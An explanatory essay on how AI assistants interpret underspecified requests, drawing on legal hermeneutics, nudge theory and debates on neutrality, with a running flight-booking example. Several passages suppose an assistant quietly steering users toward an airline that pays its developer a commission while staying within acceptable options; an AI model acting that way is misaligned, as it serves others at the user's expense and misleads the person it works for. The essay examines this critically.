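# Defaults and framing when an AI assistant carries out an underspecified request

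## What has to be decided when a request leaves things unsaid?

An underspecified request can be fulfilled in several materially different ways, and its wording does not make clear which to choose. Nearly all requests are like this to some degree, including those people make to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user might ask for a summary without giving its length or intended reader, or ask for a hotel or a plain account of a tax proposal. The assistant then has to decide how to read the request, which options to show and in what order, and what to stress or leave out. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about whether it can do this without pushing the user one way or another.

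Lawyers came to the question early, since statutes and wills are also instructions that someone other than their author has to carry out. In 1839 the German-born political writer Francis Lieber, in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, put it in terms of a kitchen errand. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". The servant cannot obey, Lieber argued, without interpreting the order, however easily and quickly he does it. He has to supply eight things for himself:

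1. He should go at once or when he has finished his other work, or, if the order comes in the evening, the next day at the usual hour.
2. The money is for the meat and is not a present to him.
3. He should buy the kind and cut that the household normally uses for soup.
4. He should get the best meat he can for a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's usual butcher or to some convenient stall, and not needlessly far.
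6. He should bring back the change.
7. He should carry the meat home in good faith and add nothing unpleasant or harmful to it.
8. The meat is for the family and not for himself.

Lieber thought a housekeeper who feared misunderstanding would not help herself by spelling all of this out, because each of the eight points would need further explanation. She would have to say what counts as a fair price, for example, and how far is needlessly far. Even "give me some bread" would need endless explanation if the speaker wanted to rule out every doubt, and Lieber recalled the nursery tales in which a pedant keeps clarifying his words until he starves. English lawmakers had tried to be this thorough, and Sir Robert Peel complained to the House of Commons that he nearly always lost his way in an act of parliament before he reached the end of a single clause.

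William Hammond, the law professor who edited the 1880 edition of Lieber, added another case. In 1838 a boiler exploded on a Thames steamer and killed a fireman, and the coroner's jury recorded details as small as the ten gallons of scalding water and the half bushel of cinders. The judges still held the record invalid because it gave the date the man was aboard but not the date of the explosion, and they held that the word "instantly" did not establish when he died. Lieber advised stopping once the meaning is clear and trusting common sense and good faith for the rest.

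A servant sent to fetch soupmeat usually has no trouble. William Eskridge (1995) explains in *Fetch Some Soupmeat* that the housekeeper and servant share assumptions, which hold true as he carries out the task. But the usual hour, cut and butcher are habits of one particular house. A servant on his first day would not know them, and an AI assistant is in much the same position with each new user.

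### Where the speaker meant nothing

For Lieber, to interpret is to find the sense that the author of the words intended to convey, so interpretation cannot settle a question on which the author intended nothing. He gives the example of a bachelor, whom he calls Thomas Cumming, who made a fortune in the United States and left a large sum in his will to his nephew in England, also called Thomas Cumming. The nephew was already dead and had left an only child, a third Thomas Cumming. The uncle knew of neither the death nor the birth, so he cannot have meant the child. But it is plain enough from the will that he wanted the money to go to the English branch of the family, and Lieber concluded that the child should have it.

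In another of his cases, an old charter gave the lord high chamberlain of England the clothes the monarch wore at the coronation and required him to wear them at the next court. Then a queen came to the throne. Whoever drafted the charter had never thought of a queen's coronation, so nobody could work out what he meant the chamberlain to do about the petticoats.

Lieber called the work that such cases demand "construction". It means using what a text contains to draw conclusions about matters it does not directly express, going beyond its letter but keeping to its spirit. He thought construction was unavoidable because people cannot foresee every complicated case, and even if they could, they could not provide for them all, since each would need its own rule. Circumstances also change after a text is written, until a reader must give up either its letter or its purpose. He thought construction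 was dangerous too, because it goes beyond the words, so he wanted readers to rely on what the text contains and force nothing extraneous into it.

In *Interpretation and Construction 1*, the contract-law scholar Greg Klass identifies three situations in which Lieber calls for construction, and all three have counterparts in requests to an assistant. The text may contradict itself, as when a user wants a one-page summary that leaves nothing out. A case may arise that the author did not foresee. Or the plain meaning may conflict with a more binding rule, such as a law. Klass considers this account inadequate because it treats construction as only a supplement, used when interpretation is not enough.

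Hammond raises a more basic objection in his notes to Lieber. He asked how anyone can draw an answer out of a text that has no sense for the case at hand. He argued that the reader takes the answer from outside circumstances and a general stock of rules, and would in most instances reach the same conclusion without the text. The objection seems right for at least some cases. The uncle's will does contain evidence about the English family, but the charter contains nothing about petticoats, so whoever excuses the chamberlain from wearing them relies on a sense of what is absurd. A reader who calls both results "what the text requires" hides this difference, and with it the place where the reader's own views may have come in.

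The boundary between interpretation and construction is blurred even in the housekeeper's request. She surely meant the money to pay for the meat. It is much less clear that she was thinking about the servant adding something harmful to it, though Lieber counts forbidding this as part of her meaning. He conceded that a speaker whose words are perfectly clear will often be unsure, when pressed with a series of cases, how far he wants them to apply. He compared interpretation and construction to food and poison, which are quite distinct but sometimes hard to tell apart.

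### What counts as carrying out an instruction faithfully

Lieber wrote mainly for readers of laws and constitutions. Kent Greenawalt (1997), in *From the Bottom Up*, returned to the errand and asked how a conscientious person should carry out an everyday instruction. He used a longer version of the story, which Eskridge had told at a conference. Georgia, the head of a household, goes away and tells her housekeeper, Kent, to fetch soupmeat every Monday from Store X. He does so for some weeks, until Store X burns down and he switches to Store Y. Georgia then writes that she is worried about the children's cholesterol and wants him to buy apples, bran and oranges. The butcher tells Kent that soupmeat is the worst thing in the shop, so he buys chicken instead. Finally the city rations food, and he decides that the family should do without meat. Each step is sensible, but by the end Kent is no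 longer following any part of the original order.

Greenawalt's main claim is that no single standard tells Kent what to do. Three candidates look promising, and he finds cases against each.

One possible guide is the speaker's intention. Georgia's note tells Kent to shop on Monday, but he normally shops on Tuesday and knows that she mixes up the days of the week. If he thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that she meant Tuesday, and her intention is his only guide, he should go on Tuesday. Greenawalt doubts this, because stating the day correctly was Georgia's responsibility, and she will more readily forgive a servant who did as she wrote than one who second-guessed her and got it wrong. A defender of intention can reply that Georgia also has a broader wish for servants to take her at her word unless she has plainly slipped, and that Kent respects this wish by going on Monday. Greenawalt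 grants that this is part of the explanation. But Georgia may not realise how often she slips, and then her policy for handling slips may serve them both worse than Kent's would.

The ordinary meaning of the words is not enough either. A parent who sends a child to her room for fifteen minutes does not want her to stay there if a bear comes in at the window. In Greenawalt's other running example, a basketball coach whose team is three points up with twenty-four seconds left tells her players "Don't shoot". One player, Cheryl, is then unguarded under the basket with a shot she almost never misses. The coach may have meant to forbid every shot, or every shot except one like this. She may also never have considered the possibility, in which case there is no intention for Cheryl to recover. Cheryl can't settle the question by asking what coaches generally mean by the phrase, since a coach of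 beginners probably means something stricter than a coach of professionals.

The remaining question is how much the recipient's own judgment should count. With Store X gone, Kent believes that Store Z sells better meat, while Georgia prefers Store Y because it is more pleasant to shop there. Greenawalt thinks the weight of Kent's opinion depends on how specific Georgia's order was, how confident he is, how much the choice affects what she basically wants, and which of them both regard as the expert. Greenawalt once spent a summer working on clay tennis courts under a professional, and had no basis for trusting his own opinion over the professional's. But a gardener often knows more than the homeowner giving the instructions.

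A good subordinate weighs several considerations, and their weights shift from case to case. Greenawalt himself says that if this is a general theory, it is so vague as to be vacuous, which is a weakness for anyone who hoped for a rule to build into a machine. Two of his narrower points are firmer. More than one action may be faithful to the same instruction, because an instruction can leave a range of possibilities open. The standard a recipient uses to guide his action may also differ from the one somebody else later uses to review it.

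He adds a case that complicates neutrality. Suppose Kent's cousin owns Store Z. Georgia would not count this as a reason to spend her money there, though she may not mind if the household loses nothing by it. Kent can then choose Store Z because of the family connection without disobeying anyone. Someone can therefore carry out an instruction faithfully and still show some favouritism, as long as they choose among the options the instruction left open.

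### A flight to Berlin

That range can be wide. For example, a user tells an assistant that can find and pay for tickets, "Book me a flight to Berlin for Thursday's meeting." Some of what the user left out is easy to supply, just as the servant knew that the money was for the meat. The user means the coming Thursday, wants to land before the meeting starts, and expects the assistant to use the stored bank card only for this ticket. Five other points are harder to settle.

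| Open point | Three options |
|---|---|
| Price against time | cheap with a long stopover; mid-priced with a short one; expensive and direct |
| Airline | any of three carriers on the route |
| Emissions | low, middling or high for the journey |
| Departure airport | the nearest; one across the city; one an hour away by train |
| Refundability | no refund; changes for a fee; full refund |

If each of the five points has three options, 3⁵ = 243 different bookings fulfil the request, assuming airlines sell every combination. No real timetable would, but real requests also have more than five open points. Adding a choice among three kinds of seat would raise the number to 729. A user who asks for a direct, refundable flight fixes two of the five points but still leaves 27 possible bookings, which illustrates Lieber's regress.

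*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, says Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to pick from, while a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. Claude should also respect preferences that users would not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they already use. It should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and ask the user when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

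This covers interpretation in Lieber's sense and goes somewhat beyond it. For the flight, the assistant can use the mention of a meeting, because a person with a fixed appointment has reason to avoid a tight connection and perhaps to pay for a ticket that allows changes. But "Berlin", "Thursday" and "meeting" have no bearing on emissions or on which of three similar airlines to use. If the assistant knows nothing else about the user, Hammond's objection applies in full, and the assistant has to base the choice on something other than the request.

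Not all 243 bookings would be faithful in Greenawalt's sense. An assistant that bought the most expensive of several otherwise identical tickets would do what the request literally said but serve the user badly. Suppose thirty bookings remain after the plainly bad ones are ruled out. Each is a defensible reading of the request, so the user could not justly accuse the assistant of disobeying by choosing any of them. If the company behind the assistant earned a commission from one airline, the assistant could choose that airline every time and stay within the thirty, as Kent could with his cousin's shop.

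### Four kinds of choice, and three terms

An assistant makes four kinds of choice when it handles such a request: interpretation, ordering, emphasis and omission. Interpretation, which from here on covers both of Lieber's operations, is how the assistant reads the request and how it fills in what the user did not think about. The other three are easiest to see when the assistant offers the user a few flights before buying anything. It must put the flights in some order, and it must emphasise some of their features, perhaps by leading with the price or the arrival time. It must also omit 240 of the possible bookings if it lists only three, as well as facts about those three that it did not think worth including. The list also leaves out the train, which a traveller who lives in Hamburg might well have preferred.

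An assistant that books immediately and reports back also makes these choices. It shows one option and omits 242, and its confirmation message still puts some detail first.

A default is what happens on a point the user has not decided. If the user says nothing about refunds and the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket, non-refundable was the default. Unlike a pre-ticked box on a web form, which the customer can see and untick, an assistant's default may be just a habit, and the user may learn of it only from the result, if at all. Anthropic uses "default" for what Claude does without specific instructions, and lets users and the businesses that build products on Claude change many of these behaviours.

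Such a default differs from the servant's guess in scale, because the servant chooses a butcher for only one family. Anthropic observes that because so many people send Claude messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices, and suggests imagining a thousand different users sending the same message. If a thousand travellers ask for a flight to Berlin and the assistant always picks the same airline, that airline gains a thousand passengers who expressed no preference for it.

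Framing is how someone presents facts or options through wording, emphasis and selection. "Saves €90 with one easy change in Frankfurt" and "arrives three hours later and depends on a connection" can both be true of the same itinerary, but someone who reads only the first may well choose differently from someone who reads only the second.

Choice architecture is how options are presented to a chooser, including their order, number and wording, and which one is the default. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in 2008, thinking more of cafeterias and pension plans than of software. It includes the other two terms. Anyone who lays out options is a choice architect, whether or not they think about the effect, so an assistant that offers three flights to Berlin does the same job as a cafeteria manager who decides which dishes go at eye level.

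### The neutral official

Public administration has an ideal against which to test all this. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber held that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order as conscientiously as if it matched his own conviction. This applies even to an order he thinks wrong, once he has objected and the superior has insisted. Taking sides is the business of politicians, and the official should administer "without scorn and bias". An assistant that serves the user's goal seems to fit this description better than most officials could, since it has no career to advance or relatives to favour. Anthropic also allows Claude to object as the official does. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns and should then try to do it the user's way.

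However, Weber's rule applies only when there is an order. The user asked for a flight to Berlin but said nothing about the airline, emissions or refunds, so on those points the assistant has no instruction to put above its own leanings. Even if it shows a list, one flight has to come first. The inevitability argument is that because some arrangement is unavoidable and every arrangement influences the chooser, the arranger may or should pick one for its effects.

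## Does the lack of a neutral default make neutral execution impossible?

The inevitability argument usually starts in a cafeteria. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a director who notices that customers take more of whatever food comes early in the line. She has to put the dishes in some order, and she could do it in four ways:

1. She could pick the order she thinks will leave customers best off, all things considered.
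2. She could pick at random.
3. She could pick the order she thinks will make customers as obese as possible.
4. She could give customers what she thinks they would choose on their own.

Sunstein and Thaler expect nobody to recommend the random order or the fattening one. People who dislike paternalism, which here means influencing people's choices to make them better off, will want the director to give customers what they would choose on their own, but there may be no such choice. Suppose a customer takes whichever comes first, the salad or the lasagne. The director can't copy the choice he would have made without her, because he only forms a preference at the counter, where the order of the dishes influences him. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she can't avoid a mild form of paternalism, so she should aim for the order that does customers the most good.

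Their claim covers a middle range of choices, where several options are acceptable and the chooser has no firm view. They don't deny that people have preferences. A cafeteria that served healthy but horrible food would lose its customers, and no form, however well designed, would get most workers to save 99 per cent of their pay.

Much of their evidence comes from 401(k)s, American workplace savings plans that employees traditionally joined by returning a form. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employees joined automatically unless they opted out. A majority also kept the preset contribution of 3 per cent of pay, although fewer than one in a hundred earlier employees had chosen that rate. So an employer who wants to do "what most employees want" gets a different answer depending on which form it hands out.

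This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Sunstein and Thaler also report that where employers add their own money, most employees eventually join under either rule, but later if they have to return the form. Some of the late joiners presumably wanted to join all along but had lost the form. So the figures show that an employer can't infer employees' preferences from their behaviour, but they don't prove that employees had none. That is enough to rule out the strategy of giving people what they would choose anyway, at least for a director who has only their behaviour to go on.

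In other cases the strategy works well. When a change in tax law let employees pay for parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago switched everyone to the new arrangement unless they objected. Parking cost up to $1,200 a year, and Sunstein and Thaler couldn't think of any employee who would rather pay for it out of taxed income.

The flight to Berlin involves both kinds of detail. As with the parking, the assistant knows without asking that the traveller wants to arrive before the meeting starts. The choice between three similar airlines is like the salad and the lasagne. If she has never thought about them, she will probably take whichever the assistant puts first, and would have been just as content with another. Refundability is somewhere in between. She may have no view until she sees what a refundable ticket costs, and then her view may depend on how the assistant describes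 the extra charge.

If the assistant follows Sunstein and Thaler and picks the booking that does the most good, it still has to decide who should benefit. They allow that an arranger may also steer people for the benefit of others, which they call libertarian benevolence. Defaulting to low-emission flights would be an example, since the traveller pays and other people get most of the benefit.

### Can an arranger influence people without meaning to?

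Critics of the argument mostly accept that any order of dishes will influence customers, but they deny that this entitles the director to choose an order for its influence. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch make this objection in a 2010 article, which Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They argue that someone who shapes people's choices on purpose "imposes the will of one agent on another," even if those people would have been just as badly swayed without any planning.

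Hausman and Welch imagine that subliminal messages work and that a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" during evening television. They think this might threaten liberty more than a fine for not wearing a seat belt does, because the driver knows about the fine and makes up her own mind, which the viewer has no chance to do. They also concede that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable, and that students in a cafeteria line will respond to where the food is placed, however it got there.

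Till Grüne-Yanoff objects to nudges because governments use them "with the intention of affecting people's choices" (quoted in Grill 2014, *Expanding the Nudge*). In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt reports a related worry about "alien control", meaning power over citizens that those citizens can't control.

Two booking assistants might show a traveller identical lists of flights, with the same airline on top. One sorts flights by departure time because travellers find a timetable easy to scan, and that airline happens to fly earliest. The other puts the airline first because its developer wants to sell more of that airline's tickets. Both lists influence the traveller equally, but for the critics, only the second developer has imposed its will on her.

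Grill agrees with the critics that a designer can shape a place without steering people. A park designer can decide everything by cost and beauty, and nobody has steered the people who then meditate in the Zen garden or play football on the open lawn. But he rejects the moral weight that critics give to the difference between intended and unintended influence. He sees nothing wrong with the designer painting the litter bins yellow because people then drop less litter, even though the colour gives nobody a reason to be tidy. He thinks someone entitled to shape a place may do so to influence behaviour, provided the aim is a legitimate one for them.

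He also thinks an artificial environment isn't morally neutral merely because nobody planned its effects. If switching to a better arrangement would have no downside, keeping the old one needs as much justification as changing it. The developer with the timetable can explain the list by saying "We only sorted by time", but that doesn't show that they should keep it.

### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, rebuild the inevitability argument to meet the objection about intention. They first give up several claims that earlier defenders had conflated. Paternalism is avoidable, since a manager can arrange food for profit. Nudging is avoidable too, since a nudge has to be easy to resist and she can instead hide the desserts in another building. It is true that every setting has some influence,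 but this is trivial, and the critics never denied it.

They instead defend a claim that depends on what the arranger knows. Carolyn manages a school cafeteria and is an expert on how settings affect behaviour. She can predict roughly what customers will take under each arrangement she could choose, including the one that results if she does nothing. When a customer who has read about these effects complains that she is manipulating him, she answers that she has to choose some arrangement and knows how any of them will influence what customers take.

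Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effect of only one arrangement. If he tries it on his customers, the same complaint is fair, because he could have chosen not to use it.

Both managers control where the food goes, but only Carolyn controls the effects, because controlling them requires knowing what they will be. She can't give up that control by doing nothing, since she also knows what will happen if she leaves the food where it is.

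The case of a third manager, James, shows why inaction doesn't help. The customer organises a protest and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who don't know how layout affects choices, happen to lay the food out almost exactly as she did. James then arrives with all of Carolyn's expertise, sees how the layout will influence customers, likes the effect and leaves the food where it is. The customer's complaint applies to him as much as to Carolyn, whether or not it is justified.

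Carolyn needs a decent record of predicting which options an arrangement will help and which it will hurt, but she doesn't have to be a perfect forecaster. A casino can arrange its floor so that most gamblers go home with less money than they brought, without knowing whether a particular man will stay at the roulette table. Ivanković and Moles treat that record as a threshold. Bridget, who appears in a footnote, falls short of it because she understands several techniques well but has no idea what the other arrangements would do, and nothing forces her to use the techniques she knows.

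The argument is most open to attack when it moves from knowing an effect to intending it. Ivanković and Moles hold that when an arranger is fairly certain of a side effect, it matters much less whether she wanted it. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people often judged a harm that someone merely foresaw as if it were intended. But they concede that the subjects usually did not treat foreseen benefits this way. The experiments therefore support the argument only where an arrangement does harm, and healthy cafeteria layouts are meant to bring benefits.

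Another of their cases is more convincing. A manager could prominently display food with added iron, which would help most customers but could seriously harm the few who have hemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. She would be responsible for that harm even if she only wanted to help the others. She would also be responsible if she had inherited the layout and knew what it did.

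Suppose nobody has adjusted one cafeteria, and an expert has arranged another to promote healthy food. Ivanković and Moles conclude only that the lack of adjustment doesn't count in favour of the first. People may still judge which arrangement is better by the customers' own goals, by cost, or by some natural order of dishes. The argument therefore allows someone to arrange the food but doesn't establish how they should arrange it. Sunstein and Thaler's view that the arrangement should serve the customers' welfare needs a separate argument.

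Suppose a developer knows that listing Berlin flights by price leads most undecided travellers to choose one airline, and that listing them by arrival time leads most of them to choose another. The developer cannot claim that either order is neutral. But this does not justify favouring the airline that pays the developer a commission, and the traveller can still object to such favouritism.

Opponents have two main replies. The first is that people can resist the influence of an arrangement if they stop and think. Ivanković and Moles answer with the example of Jeff, a student who reads the posters about food choices for several days but then has exams to worry about. He stops paying attention, and the layout influences him again. The second reply is to remove the expert, either by hiring only people who know nothing about behaviour or by shuffling the options. Ivanković and Moles find a randomised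 park or cafeteria hard to picture. Software can easily shuffle flights, but somebody has to filter out the bad ones first, and for Berlin that step had already cut 243 bookings to 30.

### Whose choices are they to shape?

Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (2022) defends deliberate steering on different grounds. Someone who arranges options will contribute to what other people choose whether she likes it or not. Pedersen argues that deciding which behaviour to contribute to is often within her own legitimate sphere of control. On this view, a supermarket that puts its cigarettes out of sight is deciding what it will help to bring about, not replacing the smoker's judgment with its own.

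The defence fits a supermarket better than it fits an assistant. A supermarket arranges its own goods on its own shelves, while an assistant that books a flight spends the traveller's money on the traveller's behalf, like the housekeeper with his cousin's shop in Greenawalt's story. A developer may well have the right to decide that its product won't sell tickets for an airline with a bad safety record, but it is much harder to see why the choice among thirty acceptable tickets should fall within the developer's sphere rather than the traveller's. The cafeteria director also differs from an assistant, because she serves everyone in the line and isn't getting lunch on behalf of any one person.

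Defenders of nudging also answer that the traveller loses nothing, because she can always choose differently. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies to critics that nudges leave people's agency intact, and that people always exercise it within some choice architecture.

Mills (2017), in *The Choice Architect's Trilemma*, doubts that an opt-out is worth so much. People have limited attention, and thinking hard about one decision leaves less for the next. He calls this burden a friction cost and argues that nudges work by imposing it, making reflection harder so that people follow whatever comes easily. People cannot deliberately use an opt-out that takes more attention than they can spare. On his account, a nudge will be hard to avoid on purpose, no different from ordinary policy, or ineffective.

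In the booking example, the assistant might show a traveller who is running between meetings a single flight with a countdown on the fare. That would probably work, and she would have little chance to deliberately resist it. Or it might show her the flight and say it is the cheapest refundable one. She can weigh that, but it is only ordinary advice. Or it might suggest a flight while also pressing her to consider others. Mills thinks the two pushes may cancel out, leaving her with more work and no closer to a decision.

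Mills says that his account of how nudges work is partly speculative, and the case for ineffectiveness is the least secure. If most people accept the suggestion after thinking about it, the suggestion has still steered them. But ineffectiveness is a fault only if someone wants the nudge to succeed, and a developer trying not to influence the choice of airline would want it to be ineffective.

Hausman later moved some way towards the advocates of nudging. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he accepts that people often construct their preferences on the spot. It then makes little sense to justify a nudge by the "true" preferences it supposedly uncovers, since a person may be just as happy whichever way the nudge sends her. Hausman relies instead on rules of thumb about what is good for people. To justify putting fruit ahead of chocolate mousse, a cafeteria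 owner needs to know that fruit is healthier, that health is good, and that mousse has no other generally important benefit over fruit.

Hausman's test sorts the open points of the booking quite well. A flight with a comfortable connection passes, because missing the meeting is bad and a tight connection has little to recommend it in itself. A refundable ticket does not clearly pass, because a non-refundable one has the important benefit of a lower price. No rule of thumb applies to the choice between three similar airlines. An assistant that follows Hausman would have a reason for some of its defaults but would have to settle the rest some other way.

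### Procedure, aim and effect

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. A neutral procedure favours no side. Neutrality of aim requires the state to do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another (Rawls, quoted in Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*). A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole view of life and of right and wrong. Neutrality of effect would mean that no side in fact gained. Rawls considered this impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably change which outlooks flourish, and he thought it futile to try to cancel this out.

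An assistant can meet one of these standards and miss another. Suppose it always books the cheapest flight that lands at least two hours before the meeting. This rule treats all airlines alike, so the assistant is neutral between them in procedure. If the developer doesn't care which airline benefits, it is also neutral in aim. But it isn't neutral in effect, because the budget carrier gets most of the passengers.

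The cafeteria argument rules out neutrality of effect for choices on which people have no settled preference. An arrangement has no effect only if people choose what they would have chosen without any arrangement, and in these cases there is no such choice to compare against. The argument does not rule out neutrality of aim, because a director can choose an order for the dishes without wanting anyone to eat more salad.

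A developer can have a procedure that is neutral between particular sides, but not one that is neutral between everything anyone might care about. A rule for choosing flights can be neutral between airlines, for example, but "cheapest first" suits travellers who are short of money and "earliest first" suits those who are short of time. The choice between these rules can't be neutral between thrift and speed.

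A developer can still be neutral in its aims, but Carolyn's case shows that this is a poor excuse. Once the developer knows that its rule sends most undecided passengers to the budget carrier, it can't justify keeping the rule just by saying it never meant to favour that carrier. It has to defend the rule by its benefits, such as saving travellers money.

An assistant can also aim to be neutral while having values. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) set out to correct the impression that a liberal theory of justice can use ideas of the good only as means to other things. Similarly, an assistant may value punctuality and honest prices without wanting to favor one airline over another.

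Joseph Raz criticised neutrality as an ideal for states, but he also wrote that it "can be a matter of degree", and that a government can depart from it to a greater or lesser extent. This offers some hope for neutrality of effects as well. Fisher and colleagues start from this idea to make AI systems more neutral, though not perfectly so. But Iwasa, in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, reads Raz as holding that states can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality, partly because both helping and not helping someone can count as neutral or as non-neutral.

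These two views of Raz seem to conflict, but the conflict eases once we specify the baseline from which degrees of neutrality are measured. Suppose that on the route to Berlin, airline A has 60 per cent of the seats, B has 30 and C has 10. Three assistants each book a thousand travellers who have no preference between the airlines. Neutral booking might mean giving each airline an equal share of the passengers, or a share that matches its share of the seats. The table shows how many of each assistant's passengers would have to change airline to meet each standard.

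| Bookings on A, B and C | Distance from equal shares | Distance from shares of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 600, 300, 100 | 267 | 0 |
| 400, 300, 300 | 67 | 200 |
| 1,000, 0, 0 | 667 | 400 |

Whether the assistant in the top row is more neutral than the one below it depends on the standard, and nothing about the flights determines which standard to use. Iwasa finds this difficulty in Raz. But the assistant that sends everyone to airline A is less neutral than both of the others on either standard. People can therefore agree that some defaults are more one-sided than others without agreeing on what perfect neutrality would be, although such comparisons will not rank every pair of defaults.

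### Political neutrality in AI

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that an AI system cannot fully achieve it. Several of their reasons come from the philosophers, and some are stronger than others.

Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so someone who rejects those values will not find it neutral. This does little to show that neutral execution is impossible, because an assistant committed to tolerance can still be even-handed between two parties that accept it, just as a referee committed to the rules of football can be fair to both teams.

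Another reason is that the middle of the political spectrum is no more neutral than its ends, because moderate views are political views too. Similarly, a mid-priced ticket with a short stopover is a particular compromise between money and time, and it won't suit a traveller who wants the cheapest or the fastest flight. This is an objection to an assistant that takes the middle position on every question, but a weaker one to an assistant that describes several positions and adopts none.

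Fisher and colleagues' third reason is that taking no position quietly helps whichever side is stronger. This is often true. If an assistant books whichever airline most people already use, for example, the biggest carrier gains. But they state the claim more flatly than Raz does in Iwasa's account, where not helping may or may not favor the stronger side. The claim is also only about effects, so an assistant that stays out of a dispute may still be neutral in aim.

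They add that nobody could verify neutrality anyway, because consequences are uncertain and a decision-maker's true intentions are hidden. This is hard to reconcile with the newest form of the inevitability argument. Carolyn is responsible for her arrangement because she can predict its effects. If an assistant's developer can also predict the effects of its defaults, it can measure roughly how far each one favours one side, once it has stated a baseline. If it can't, it doesn't control those effects in the sense that Carolyn does. So a critic cannot claim both that the developer knows a default's effects and that those effects are unknowable.

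Hidden intentions may also be less of an obstacle with software than with people. A tester could give the booking assistant the same request twice and change only which airline pays the commission. If the bookings shift to whichever airline pays, the assistant is not neutral between airlines, whatever anyone says they intended. If they don't, the tester has ruled out bias from the commission, but the assistant may still favour an airline for some other reason.

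The technical reasons concern how developers build language models, which learn from text that people wrote and selected, and then from people's ratings of their answers. Both sources can carry a political lean that nobody planned. Answers also vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average may still lean in a particular reply. Whether that counts against the model depends on the sense of neutrality. If an assistant picked among the three airlines by a fair draw, each traveller would get only one of them, but few people would call that draw biased.

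Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques developers can use to approximate neutrality. They also allow that neutrality of justification, which requires that political principles not rest on the superiority of one idea of the good life, may be possible for people who accept the tolerance behind it. Their title claims more than their reasons support, since they rule out only complete neutrality.

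### Is the developer Carolyn or Bill?

For bookings, the developer of an assistant is in much the same position as Carolyn. It can send the assistant the same request a thousand times and count how often it picks each airline. It can also show half its users the flights sorted by price and the other half the flights sorted by arrival time, and compare what they buy. It won't know which flight a particular traveller will take, just as Carolyn doesn't know what the angry customer will eat. But a single default applies to everyone who sends a similar request, so the developer needs to predict what the group will do.

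James may be an even closer match. An assistant can come out of training preferring an airline by accident, without the developer ever having decided that it should, just as the cafeteria staff put together their layout without thinking. A developer that finds this habit in a test and leaves it is doing what James did.

Ivanković and Moles remarked in a footnote that AI might one day eliminate the role of choice architect, though they thought this was a distant prospect. A booking assistant seems instead to transfer the role from the airline to the assistant's developer, because the traveller now deals with whatever the developer's system shows her rather than the layout of the airline's website.

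A developer could try to stay in Bill's position by not running the tests. On Ivanković and Moles's definition that might work, since without the knowledge the developer would lack control over the effects. This looks like a weakness in their account. Bill would need years of study to learn what Carolyn knows, whereas a company that could find out in an afternoon and chooses not to has a much worse excuse. They do argue that competent arrangers are better than ignorant ones. That gives the developer a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't settle what the developer owes people if it refuses.

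Other requests leave the developer with less knowledge. If a user asks for a plain account of a tax proposal, the developer has no ticket sales to count afterwards. To be in Carolyn's position, it would have to know what readers came to think of the tax and what they would have thought after a different but equally accurate summary. It could learn some of this from experiments, for some topics and readers, and would then be more like Bridget, who knows a few techniques well and hardly knows the alternatives. Hausman and Welch's objection still applies in full to such requests. If a developer had learned only that readers remember the last argument best, and put its own side last for that reason, it would be like Bill, using the one technique it knew when it could have chosen not to.

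## What does an assistant assume when the request is silent?

An assistant fills in what a request leaves open based mainly on its training text, later training in which people or other AI systems rated its answers, and instructions from the company that deploys it. Developers rarely settle such points one at a time, and they usually learn what their assistant assumes only by counting its answers, though researchers have now done a good deal of this counting.

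### Where the assumptions come from

A language model first learns to predict the next words across a vast collection of writing, so it learns which meanings are common. Most pages that mention Berlin are about the German capital, so a model will read "Berlin" that way. This suits nearly every user, though someone in New Hampshire who asks for a bus to Berlin may mean the local town. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous requests, describes a recurring error in which models took the globally dominant meaning, such as the United States over the United Kingdom or a film over a radio programme, even when the user explicitly intended the other. The models also ignored phrases such as "second win" and answered about the first, the latest or the most common one.

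Models don't reproduce these frequencies in proportion. A setting called temperature controls how closely a model keeps to its most likely answer, and at a temperature near zero the model gives almost the same answer every time. If a model gives a 60 per cent probability to one reading of a request and 40 per cent to another, nearly all users at that setting will get an answer based on the first.

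The later training on ratings can create habits that no user asked for, such as opening with a summary. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, suspect that developers build the most widely shared expectations into their models during this training. The ratings can also make answers more alike. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, cite earlier work in which models trained on people's preferences gave less varied answers than models trained only on examples.

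The company that deploys the assistant can add standing instructions, which the user usually doesn't see. A travel firm might tell its assistant to choose refundable fares unless the customer objects. Other instructions cover only how the assistant should handle gaps in a request. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build web applications from designs, tells them that no user is available and that they should "pick the most reasonable option silently and proceed". A run that ends with a question counts as a failure. The instruction doesn't specify which option is reasonable, so the agent has to fall back on its training.

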